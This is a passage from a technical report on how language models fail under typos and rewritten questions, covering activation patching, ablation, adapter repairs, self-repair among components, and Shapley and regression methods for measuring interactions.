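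A full audit would take considerable compute, but far less than training a model. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and so 128 sublayers. Testing the intact model and each version with one sublayer removed on 500 questions, both in clean text and under each of Garg and Beck's 24 corrupted conditions, would take 129 × 25 × 500, or about 1.6 million, answers of at most 32 tokens each. Twenty random controls would add 250,000 answers.

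## Restoring clean activations to find where damage spreads

Removing a component while a model processes corrupted text shows whether the model needs that component. Activation patching instead restores the component's clean value to see whether the answer recovers.

### How activation patching works

The method takes three runs of the model.

1. Run the model on the clean input and save the components' outputs.
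2. Run it on the corrupted input and record how much worse the answer is.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its output with the saved clean value and let all later layers compute from there.

Chan and colleagues compare the three runs with a recovery formula, where $O$ is any measure of the output:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{O_{\text{patched}} - O_{\text{corrupted}}}{O_{\text{clean}} - O_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%$$

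Suppose $O$ is the margin, the score of the right answer minus the score of the best wrong one. In a hypothetical model, the margin is +3 on the clean question and −1 on the misspelt one. Restoring head A brings it to +1, a recovery of (1 + 1)/(3 + 1), or 50%, and the answer is right again. Restoring head B brings it to −0.2, a recovery of 20%, but the answer is still wrong. Labiosa and colleagues count the failures that a patch turns into correct answers, so they would give A full credit and B none. The formula can also mislead when corruption barely changes the output. If the misspelt question had a margin of +2.9, a patch that raised it by 0.1 would count as a complete recovery.

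Patching tests whether restoring a component's clean activation is sufficient to repair the answer, while ablation tests whether the component is necessary, so the two can give different results for the same component. For example, a typo might spoil the output of two heads that each pass on a number from the question. If the model needs only one of them, ablating either head on the clean question does no harm, but restoring either one on the misspelt question repairs the answer. If the model needs both, ablating either one breaks the clean answer, and restoring only one repairs nothing.

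### Why typos are hard to patch

Each saved activation belongs to a token position. A typo that splits a word into more tokens shifts every later token, so patching inserts the later tokens' saved activations at the wrong words.

Chan and colleagues avoided this by patching only under corruptions that keep the number of tokens the same. Two of their six types qualified: replacing tokens with random ones, and shuffling the tokens within a stretch of text. The other four (random characters, keyboard typos, random words and synonyms) can change the token count, so they did not use patching to study the most realistic kind of damage.

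Another solution is to patch only the last token of the prompt, which has a counterpart in both versions even if the earlier tokens differ. This finds only the damage that has already reached the last position.

Misaligned tokens also complicate comparisons of internal values without patching. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-2's representations of clean and corrupted text were least alike when the corruption was random characters or keyboard typos. They had cut all texts to 128 tokens so that the two sets of values had the same size, but the same position could still hold different words. They therefore caution that the low similarity reflects both damage and misalignment.

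### Where representations diverge

Labiosa and colleagues asked which layers are responsible when a model fails on corrupted maths problems from GSM8K. To find out, they measured where the corruption changes the representation most, where restoring clean activations repairs the answer, and where a small trained addition to the model can compensate.

They used five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters and six types of corruption. Typos and scanning errors affected 5% of characters. Spacing errors, swapped capitals and speech-like substitutions affected 10%. Homophones, such as "their" for "there", replaced 20% of words in the main tests. For each layer $l$, the researchers averaged the residual stream over all tokens and compared the direction of the two averages:

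$$D(l) = 1 - \cos\big(\bar{h}_l^{\text{clean}}, \bar{h}_l^{\text{corrupted}}\big)$$

This divergence is 0 when the averages point in the same direction. Averaging over tokens makes it possible to compare texts of different lengths, but it hides which words changed.

In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, divergence started large, and between a fifth and three fifths of it disappeared by the last layer. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, divergence started small and grew with depth. Almost none of the initial divergence disappeared in these three models, except with homophones, where more than a third did.

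The build-up was stronger in larger models. The researchers divided the average divergence in the deepest third of the layers by that in the shallowest third. In the Qwen2.5 family, this ratio was 1.59 at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.90 at 7 billion and 4.10 at 14 billion, and it rose with model size for every type of corruption. Two Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters had ratios of 2.08 and 5.29, but they come from different releases.

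A model with a larger build-up can still be more robust. On three further types of typo, divergence in the last layer was about four to five times as large in Llama-3-8B as in Phi-3.5, but Llama kept 87% to 90% of the answers it had got right on clean text, compared with 60% to 72% for Phi. Divergence measures how far the representation moved, and much of that movement may make no difference to the answer.

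### Where patching repairs the answer

Patching a single layer repaired the most answers when that layer was early, between layers 1 and 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama-3-8B. However, differences in divergence between failed and successful problems appeared in later layers. In Phi-3.5, they were close to zero up to layer 14 for most corruptions and largest from layer 28 onwards.

Only Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B passed the researchers' 80% check, which restores every layer at once by patching. The table gives each model's result and the rank correlation across layers between divergence and single-layer recovery.

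| Model | Divergence | Repaired by restoring all layers | Correlation with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | early, then shrinks | 100% | −0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | builds up | 90% | −0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | builds up | at most 65% | −0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | builds up | 67% | +0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | early, then shrinks | 60% | +0.39 |

In both models that passed, restoring the representation helped least at the layers where corruption had changed it most. Labiosa and colleagues argue that divergence and recovery therefore cannot be two noisy measurements of the same thing, because they would then be positively correlated.

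The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because neighbouring layers behave alike. The researchers estimate that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations. Even with five, one ranking would be the exact reverse of the other by chance once in 120 times, so the reported p-values of less than 0.001 seem too low.

Patching itself could also produce part of the negative correlation. When a model generates a solution, each layer uses the values it computed for the question. Restoring the question's values at layer 1 also cleans what all later layers compute from them, while restoring them at layer 28 leaves 27 earlier layers with corrupted values. Recovery would then tend to fall with depth in any model, and if divergence rises with depth, recovery and divergence would be negatively correlated regardless of what the corruption did. Phi-3.5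 fits this explanation less easily because its divergence is high at the start. Its correlation of −0.88 would make sense if the initial spike lasted only a layer or two and divergence then climbed slowly.

The larger Qwen2.5-14B did pass the check, at 85%. Restoring one layer repaired an average of 73% of failures when that layer was in the first third of the model, 71% in the middle third and 42% in the last. The best layer to restore was layer 23 of 48, so the earliest layers are not always the best. Random values repaired a fifth of the failures in this model, so the size of all these effects is uncertain.

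### Patching single heads

Chan and colleagues patched finer components, the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2, on passages from Wikipedia with 30% corruption. They wanted to know whether the heads that restore the most share a known function, so they scored each head on four:

- attending to the previous token
- attending to an earlier copy of the current token
- attending to the token that followed an earlier copy
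- copying, which means raising the probability of whatever token the head attends to

The copying score measures how often a token passed through the head's weights is among the five tokens that it most strongly promotes. The score was computed over 5,000 vocabulary items.

Copying was the only one of the four with a strong link to recovery. Averaged by head, its correlation with recovered loss was 0.76 when random tokens replaced real ones and 0.64 when tokens were shuffled. Controlling for each head's layer and weight size lowered these correlations to 0.73 and 0.51. A plausible reason for the link is that a copying head promotes whatever token it attends to, including a random one, so restoring its clean value stops it from promoting wrong tokens as well as making it promote the right ones again. But the heads that copy most may simply influence the output more, in ways that layer and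 weight size do not capture. Chan and colleagues therefore claim only an association, not a specific mechanism.

They also compared random token replacements with harmful ones. For the harmful version, they chose positions at random, used the gradient of the loss to shortlist 50 replacements at each position, and kept the one that raised the loss most. For the control, they put a random token at each of the same positions, so any difference between the two comes from the choice of token.

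| GPT-2 | Loss, chosen tokens | Loss, random tokens | Change in output, chosen | Change in output, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of tokens | 5.38 | 4.81 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 30% of tokens | 11.03 | 8.52 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The chosen tokens did more damage in all six models tested, four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5. The loss probably exaggerates the difference. By the researchers' formula, it covers every token in the altered text, including the replacements, so an attack can raise it just by inserting tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The other measure avoids this because it compares the text the model goes on to write, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, and it shows a gap of 0.07 at both rates. Nobody patched heads under the chosen replacements, so the copying result may not extend to attacks.

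### Shared signs of failure in two larger models

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether different kinds of rewriting cause models to fail in the same way. They tested rewritten questions rather than surface damage such as typos, scanning errors and random tokens. They gave Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B 500 MMLU questions, each rewritten in six ways. Some rewrites added irrelevant information and others rearranged the grammar. Of the rewrites of questions that each model had answered correctly in the original wording, about 8% made Qwen fail and 7% made Gemma fail.

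A simple classifier predicted these failures well from three measurements. For Qwen, these were the margin on the original question, the distance between the two versions' residual streams at the last token after layer 52, and the factor by which that distance grew by layer 54. The researchers trained the classifier on five kinds of rewriting and tested it on the sixth, using questions it had not seen. The average AUC was 0.953 for Qwen and 0.910 for Gemma, compared with 0.869 and 0.787 for the margin alone. Failures under different kinds of rewriting therefore share something measurable inside the model.

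The gain over the margin is uncertain because the researchers picked the layers using the same questions they used to measure it. On ReClor, a test of logical reasoning, the same classifier had an AUC of 0.926 for Qwen, below the 0.956 of the margin alone. Qwen failed on only 15 rewrites there, too few to settle which predictor is better.

To test for causes, Hu and colleagues moved the last token's residual stream after layer 54 part or all of the way back to its clean value. In 187 failures, moving it a quarter of the way repaired 18% of the answers, halfway 51%, three quarters 69%, and all the way 81%. They also included a control that the ablations in *Fragile Reasoning* lacked, a random disturbance of equal size. In 72 failures, moving halfway towards the clean value repaired 51%, while random changes of the same length repaired under 3%. The direction of the change therefore matters,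 and the repairs are not just the result of disturbing a near-tie.

When the changes were of equal size, the correction helped far more at layer 54 than at layer 40, whereas Labiosa and colleagues had the most success in early layers. The two results are compatible because Hu and colleagues patched only the last position, where the model predicts the answer, and information from the question has to reach that position first. This explanation also fits Garg and Beck's observation that the best position to patch moves from the corrupted words to the end of the prompt as depth increases.

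### What a successful patch carries over

A clean value from a late layer may already contain the answer. If so, restoring it would repair a failure by supplying the answer, without correcting the processing that went wrong. Hu and colleagues investigated this with the output of one component, the attention sublayer of layer 54 in Qwen.

In their first test of this kind, the researchers patched both successful and failed rewrites, and the average benefit was indistinguishable from zero for each kind of rewriting. A closer look suggested that this was because some rewrites make a question easier, and restoring the original value undoes that help. The researchers then changed the component-selection rule to focus on failures, fixed it in advance, and applied it to 250 new questions. The patch repaired 13 of 27 failures, while 108 random patches of matching size repaired none. Because the first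 result prompted the new rule, the second shows that the patch can repair some failures but does not replace the earlier finding that it does not help on average.

Next, the researchers presented the options in four different orders. The patch repaired 16 of 37 failures, while corrections borrowed from other questions with the same correct letter worked in 10 of 148 attempts. A general push towards the correct letter therefore explains only a small part of the effect. However, when they inserted the clean value from the original order into a question with reordered options, the model chose the old letter in 25% of cases, up from 0.5% without the patch. These insertions were typically five times as large as the normal correction, so the comparison is uneven, but they show that the clean value contains information about which letter to choose.

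The failures also depended on the order of the options. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure in at least one of the four orders, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four. A component that looks responsible for a failure under one order may therefore have no failure to repair under another.

Even fully replacing the activation at the last token reproduces only part of a rewrite's effect. In 601 pairs from ReClor, rewriting the question changed the margin by 1.15 on average, while putting the rewrite's layer 54 value into the clean run changed it by 0.90. The two effects differed by 0.39 on average, about a third of the rewrite's effect. This difference involves the other positions, which keep their clean values in this test.

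### Locating a fault and repairing it

A developer cannot patch a deployed model with clean activations, because the user supplies only the misspelt question. A practical repair has to change the model or its instructions, and two studies found that the place where patching works best is not a good place to make that change.

For their third measure, Labiosa and colleagues trained small adapters on corrupted maths problems paired with correct solutions. Adapters are extra weights added to a few layers while the rest of the model stays fixed. The table shows the change in accuracy on corrupted problems, in percentage points, averaged over the six corruptions and three training runs.

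| Layers with an adapter | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −6.4 | −4.0 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | | −7.8 |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −2.7 | −3.4 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −9.9 | −13.6 |

Adapters in the early and middle layers made the models worse, and those in the deepest layers made almost no difference. Larger gains in earlier experiments had come from a scoring error with truncated answers. The researchers left Mistral out of this comparison because its adapters had been trained at an unsuitable learning rate, and Gemma because its adapters changed almost nothing.

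The results of Labiosa and colleagues support the rule that a successful patch does not identify a good place for an adapter. They conclude more strongly that the layers flagged by their diagnostics are the worst places for a repair. That is true of Qwen's layers 8 to 11, but those layers were flagged by two statistics based on the model's weights and gradients, which predicted that an adapter would work best there. Patching had flagged layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5, where adapters lost about 1 point, compared with 5.3 points at layers 10 to 14. When the researchers retrained the adapters and added layers 10 to 14 for Llama, that window was the worst there too, at −12.2.

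They attribute this to the adapter changing every input, including clean ones, so that all later layers have to work with altered values. They confirmed that adapters in the earliest layers changed the processing of clean text the most. By this explanation, harm should be greatest in layers 0 to 4, but it was greatest in the middle layers. The training may also have done some of the damage, since adapters on all layers lowered accuracy on clean problems by 8 to 14 points. Training adapters the same way on uncorrupted problems would show how much of the loss is due to corruption.

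Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, found a similar mismatch in a customer-service system built from four modules, each a call to a language model. The first rewrites the customer's request, the second plans, the third (the router) chooses a tool, and the fourth writes the reply. To find which module was responsible for failures, they replaced one module's output with that of a stronger model, ran the later modules again and measured the fall in a failure score. This is activation patching applied to whole modules. Replacing the router's output lowered the score by 1.02, compared with 0.82 for the planner, 0.59 for the reply writer and 0.36 for the rewriter.

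Yoon and Kim then tried a repair that a developer could deploy, adding five examples of corrected mistakes to one module's prompt. The table shows the change in the failure score, where a positive number means more failure.

| Model running the system | Examples given to the router | Examples given to the rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | +0.24 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-32b | +0.68 | −0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.01 | −0.40 |

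Repairing the module with the most blame gave worse results than repairing the other module in all three systems, and the harm was statistically significant in the first two. The benefit of repairing the rewriter was not significant on its own after correction for multiple tests.

The researchers propose that later modules had adapted to the router's usual mistakes, so correcting the router disrupted them. They report that a measure of this adaptation was high in the two systems that got worse and zero in the third, but three systems are too few to test the idea. A simpler possible explanation is that the five examples biased the router towards the tools they featured, since they were its most serious errors, all wrong choices of tool. For Qwen3-32b, whose performance fell most, the examples came from gpt-4o-mini's mistakes, so they corrected errors that Qwen may never have made.

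The diagnosis correctly identified the router as the place to intervene. Replacing the router's output with the correct action on the test tasks lowered the failure score by 2.0 for gpt-4o-mini and 1.8 for Llama 4 Scout, the largest improvements in the study. Rewriting the router's instructions or giving it a stronger model had almost no effect, and neither repair made it produce the correct output.

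### What "the responsible component" can mean

A typo might lead to a wrong answer because the tokenizer splits the misspelt word into fragments and an early MLP fails to reassemble them. A head in the middle of the model then copies the wrong meaning to the last position, where a late layer turns it into an answer. Restoring the head's clean value would repair the answer, so the head is a damage-carrying component in this report's sense. But the head did the same thing it does on clean text, and retraining it would leave the cause in place and might harm other inputs.

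Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, make this distinction for abilities rather than faults. A component can look important under activation patching because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier components, even if its own weights do not hold the ability. To find the weights that do, they copy one component's weights into a base model from a version trained to follow instructions, keep the input the same, and measure how far the base model's internal state moves towards the trained version's. The results suggest that early components are the likely sources of the signals, heads in the middle layers collect them, and later components turn them into text.

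The same method could help to find which parts of a model make it vulnerable to typos, given two versions that differ mainly in how well they tolerate typos. One such pair is Garg and Beck's small transformer before and after training on corrupted sequences. Copying one head's weights at a time from the robust version into the original would show which heads had learned the tolerance. Activation patching on the original alone can show only where clean information would help.

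## Components that compensate for one another

Most of the tests so far remove or restore one component at a time, which can miss a component that has a working substitute. Suppose a model has two attention heads, A and B, and either one can copy the important number from a maths question to where the model writes its answer. Suppose also that a certain kind of typo disables B but not A. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

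| Model | Clean | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80 | 80 |
| Without A | 80 | 30 |
| Without B | 80 | 80 |
| Without both | 30 | 30 |

On clean questions, removing either head A or head B alone doesn't lower the model's accuracy, so an experimenter who removes one head at a time would rate both as useless. Typos disable B, which leaves the model with no backup for A. A benchmark that tests only the intact model would miss this, because accuracy is 80% with or without typos. But if something also disables A, such as a second kind of typo or a developer removing it to save computation, accuracy falls to 30%.

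Ablating A on both clean and misspelt questions reveals the loss of its backup. The ablation leaves the score unchanged on clean questions but lowers it by 50 points on misspelt ones, an interaction contrast of +50. A therefore counts as a protective component, even though it does exactly the same thing in both conditions. A positive contrast can mean either that a component does special work on corrupted text or that its backup has stopped working.

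Two further tests can distinguish these explanations. If B is A's substitute, removing A from a model that already lacks B should lower the score by 50 points on clean questions too. If the experimenter runs the misspelt question but gives B the value it had on the clean one, removing A should again leave the score unchanged. Neither result would be likely if A's function were to repair typos.

### Self-repair in trained models

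GPT-2 small has heads that behave like A and B. Three "name mover" heads help it complete a sentence with the right one of two names, the task that Li and Janson used. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right name normally leads the wrong one by a margin of 2.57. Removing all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

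McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each sublayer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a sublayer's own output adds to the score of the model's top prediction. The total effect is how much that score falls when they replaced the output with values from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation also disturbs the sublayers that follow.

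To find out why, the researchers recorded every sublayer's direct effect before and after each ablation. When they removed the attention sublayer in layer 18, the one in layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention sublayers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP sublayers, which normally lower the score of the top prediction, also lowered it less once the attention sublayer that had raised it was gone. At middle depths, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. In layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the removed sublayer accounted for 92% of the variation in how much the later ones compensated.

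Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes self-repair, because disabling random parts of a network during training would favour backup components, but this model's developers had not used dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may sometimes break components, which would also favour backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether the effect also occurs for single heads and on ordinary text. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text, using up to a million tokens from the Pile, a large training collection. Their models included GPT-2, several sizes of Pythia, and Llama-7B. They defined

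$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model overcorrected, so the correct token scored higher without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token barely predicted the effect of removing the head.

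Part of the repair came from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream. The new scale $S'$ is then smaller, and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51, or −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the 0.5 lost. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they describe this figure as a rough indication.

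This kind of repair does little to improve accuracy. Normalisation multiplies the scores of all tokens by nearly the same factor, so it can raise the correct token's score without changing which token ranks highest. The effect will therefore count as compensation in studies that measure the correct token's score, but mostly not in studies that count correct answers.

The researchers also found neurons that counteract earlier components. If a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single most helpful neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons involved varied with the text. For one head in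 Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens.

Rushing and Nanda speculate that many layers treat the residual stream as a draft answer and try to improve it. If so, a head would do little when earlier heads have already made its correction, and more when one of them has failed. GPT-2's backup name movers support this idea, since they sometimes do the main copying on other kinds of text. But heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have substitutes. Given this variety, Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

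### Every ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later components already counteract an earlier component's signal before it is removed, and that they stop when the signal is gone. On this view, they don't start compensating because the earlier component failed.

The researchers tested this by varying the strength of the signal instead of deleting it. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model they found a "core" of one or two MLP neurons. Replacing the core's value with its value on the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

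They then placed every possible replacement value on one scale. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the core's values on the two statements, $\Delta$ its value on the opposite statement minus its value on the present one, and $v$ the value that the experimenter inserts. The dose is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the core unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the core its value for the opposite statement. Ordinary ablations can give almost any dose. Suppose a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Zero ablation then gives the true statement a dose of −2, twice as far from neutral as the false statement's own value. It gives the false statement a dose of +2, which makes it look more clearly false. Mean ablation is neutral on average, but for some pairs in the study the dose reached a magnitude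 of about 5. If compensation depends on the dose, these uncontrolled doses could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found.

At each dose, the researchers measured the contribution of later "directions", which are single neurons or fixed combinations of weights that always write the same vector to the residual stream. Between −1 and +1, they found that the contribution $E_r$ of direction $r$ follows an affine law, meaning a straight line plus a constant:

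$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what the direction contributes without any true-or-false signal from the core. The slope $\gamma_r$ is how much the direction's contribution changes with that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

One neuron in the last layer of Mistral has a constant of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. It lowers the margin for the right verdict by 0.79 in the intact model, but by only 0.39 when the core's signal is neutral, and it has almost no effect when the signal is −1. Someone who only deleted the signal might conclude that the neuron was compensating for the loss, although it never helped the right answer in this range.

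A neuron like this can also make a robustness test misleading. If a typo neutralised the core's signal, removing the neuron would improve the margin by about 0.79 on clean text and 0.39 on misspelt text. The losses would be −0.79 and −0.39, so the interaction contrast would be +0.40 and the neuron would look protective. The separate losses are both negative, which shows that the model would do better without the neuron in both conditions.

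### How far the law reaches

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 passed the researchers' test, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed statistical significance. The test checked only whether the slope differed from zero, not whether the relationship was linear, so a component that stayed inactive until the signal fell below some level and then switched on could also pass.

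The doses of +½ and −½, which the researchers left out when fitting the lines, provide better evidence for a gradual response. The lines predicted the contributions at these doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. But these doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve would predict the contributions fairly well. Joining the neighbouring measurements with straight segments reduced the squared prediction error, measured in standard errors, to about a quarter of that from the fitted lines. The response is therefore smooth and roughly linear within the range, and it levels off beyond −1.

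The choice of directions limits the result more. The researchers studied only directions that promote or suppress readable words for truth and falsehood, on one task, with the answer read from a single token. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies to that selection and may differ in the rest of the model. The compensation they tracked was also small, restoring 6% to 11% of the margin that the swap destroyed in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and 11% to 27% in the versions without instruction training. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% compensation for whole sublayers on a different task, so most of the compensation they found may work in some other way.

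Ahmad and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-2 small's name-copying task, for which other researchers had already chosen the components. This time they also checked for curvature. Seven of the ten heads within reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest by far, with a slope of −0.89, was a head that earlier work had found to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict. The five backup name movers that followed the law had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Two other backups did not measurably respond.

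We can't tell from a negative slope alone whether a component was opposing the core's signal or was inactive as a backup. Another Mistral neuron in the study has a constant of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and about 0.19 when the core's signal is reversed, as a backup would. Ahmad and colleagues would say that the core normally cancels the neuron's own support for the answer, while Gong and colleagues would call the neuron dormant, and the fitted line is consistent with both descriptions. Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components may have no connection to the core's signal until an ablation activates them, and their results don't rule this out.

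The evidence supports a fixed opposing response as one common cause of self-repair, alongside normalisation and probably true backups. How the response varies with the amount of signal lost matters for robustness, because a typo may weaken a signal without destroying it. A gradual response would partly offset even a small loss, while a backup with a threshold would do nothing until the signal was nearly gone. Ahmad and colleagues changed the core's value directly and left the statements unaltered, so it is still unknown which of these happens when the damage comes from the text.

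### Measuring pairs and groups

The simplest measure of whether two components work together compares four scores on the same inputs:

$$J(A,B) = S - S^{-A} - S^{-B} + S^{-AB}$$

$S^{-AB}$ is the score with both components removed. When $J$ is zero, the loss from removing both equals the sum of the separate losses. In the two-head example, $J$ is 80 − 80 − 80 + 30, or −50, on clean questions. With typos it is 80 − 30 − 80 + 30, or 0, because B no longer works and can't compensate for A. A move from a large negative value towards zero is a sign that corruption has disabled a backup.

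With more than two components, the Shapley value is a common way to divide the credit. It comes from game theory, where it splits a payoff among players. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ components and $S(T)$ the score when only those in the set $T$ are active:

$$\phi_k = \sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{k\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[S(T\cup\{k\})-S(T)\big]$$

The Shapley value of component $k$ is the average gain from switching it on, taken over every order in which the components could be switched on. The example has two heads, A and B, and so two orders. On clean questions, each head adds 50 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each has a value of 25. With typos, A adds 50 points in either order and B adds nothing, so their values are 50 and 0. In both conditions the values add up to the 50-point difference between the intact model and the model without either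 head, but with typos A accounts for all of it.

The Shapley value does not reveal how components interact. These three hypothetical models all give each head a value of 25.

| Relation between A and B | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | $J$ | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 80 | 80 | 80 | 30 | −50 | 25 |
| Their effects add up | 80 | 55 | 55 | 30 | 0 | 25 |
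| The model needs both | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 | +50 | 25 |

The first model tolerates the loss of one head but the last does not, so robustness studies should also report pairwise interactions.

Ablating a group of components can have less effect than ablating only some of them. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small with values from prompts containing other names. This lowered the margin between the right and wrong name by 3.68, which was less than the drop from replacing only the 26 heads known to perform the task. The other 118 heads must therefore affect the answer differently depending on whether those 26 are intact, which ablating heads one at a time could not have shown.

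### Estimates from random ablations

Computing the exact Shapley values for $n$ components requires scoring all $2^n$ combinations. An experimenter can estimate them by removing components one at a time in a random order, recording each fall in the score, and averaging over many orders. In the clean two-head example, removing A lowers the score by 0 points in half of the orders and by 50 in the other half. After 100 orders, the estimate for A would have a standard error of 2.5 points.

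This estimate is inefficient for language models because they stop working long before the last component is removed. In the typo experiment by Tsuji and colleagues, removing one random draw of about 15 heads was enough to break Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024. If 15 removals usually break the model, the thousand or so that follow provide no information, and a given head is among the first 15 in only one order out of 68. Stopping each order once the score reaches the floor saves computation but does not make useful measurements more frequent.

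Shah, Ilyas and Madry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, proposed using regression instead. They ablate many random subsets of components and fit a linear formula that predicts the model's output from the components left in place:

$$\hat{S} = w_0 + \sum_k w_k z_k$$

Here $z_k$ is 1 if component $k$ is active and 0 if not, and the weight $w_k$ estimates how much the component contributes. Every run provides information about all the components. Running the same subsets on clean and corrupted inputs gives two weights for each component, and the difference between them serves as the interaction contrast.

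When one component can substitute for another, their regression weights depend on how much of the model each run removes. On clean questions, removing A lowers the score only when B is missing too, so A's weight is 25 if each run removes a random half of the components, about 5 if it removes a tenth, and less than 1 if it removes 15 heads out of 1,024. Under typos, B does nothing, so A's weight is 50 however many components each run removes. Regression on runs that remove few components would therefore show that A matters under typos, but would probably not reveal that A and B are substitutes on clean text.

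Adding a term $z_A z_B$ to the formula solves this in principle. The exact formula for the clean example is then $30 + 50z_A + 50z_B - 50z_A z_B$. But the data must include enough runs in which both heads are missing, and when each run removes 15 of 1,024 heads at random, a given pair is missing in about one run in 5,000.

### The cost of testing combinations

A model with 1,024 heads has 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 pairs of heads. Testing every pair on 500 questions and one corrupted version of each would require about 524 million answers. Using Garg and Beck's 24 corrupted conditions would raise that to 6.5 billion. Auditing single sublayers in Qwen3-32B under the same conditions would need only about 1.6 million. Testing every pair would also produce about 5,200 false positives at a 1% significance level.

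Removing heads in pairs may not be enough to detect compensation either. In GPT-2 small, three name mover heads do most of the work of copying the name to the output, and removing one of them along with one backup head leaves the other two working. In a model with 1,024 heads, there are about 178 million possible sets of three to test.

Testing only the components that do damage when disabled alone would save a lot of compute, but it would miss heads with perfect substitutes, because disabling one of these alone has no effect. Testing larger components is safer. Garg and Beck's 10-layer model, whose average accuracy barely changed when they disabled one layer's heads, has only 45 pairs of layers, so testing them all would take little compute. The 128 sublayers of Qwen3-32B form 8,128 pairs, and testing them all is feasible with fewer questions or kinds of corruption.

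### Cheaper searches for backups

Gong and colleagues avoid testing every pair by starting from a group of components that the experimenter already knows to be important. They remove this group, called $\mathcal{S}$, and look for components whose effect has grown:

$$\text{comp}_u(\mathcal{S}) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|\mathcal{S}}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

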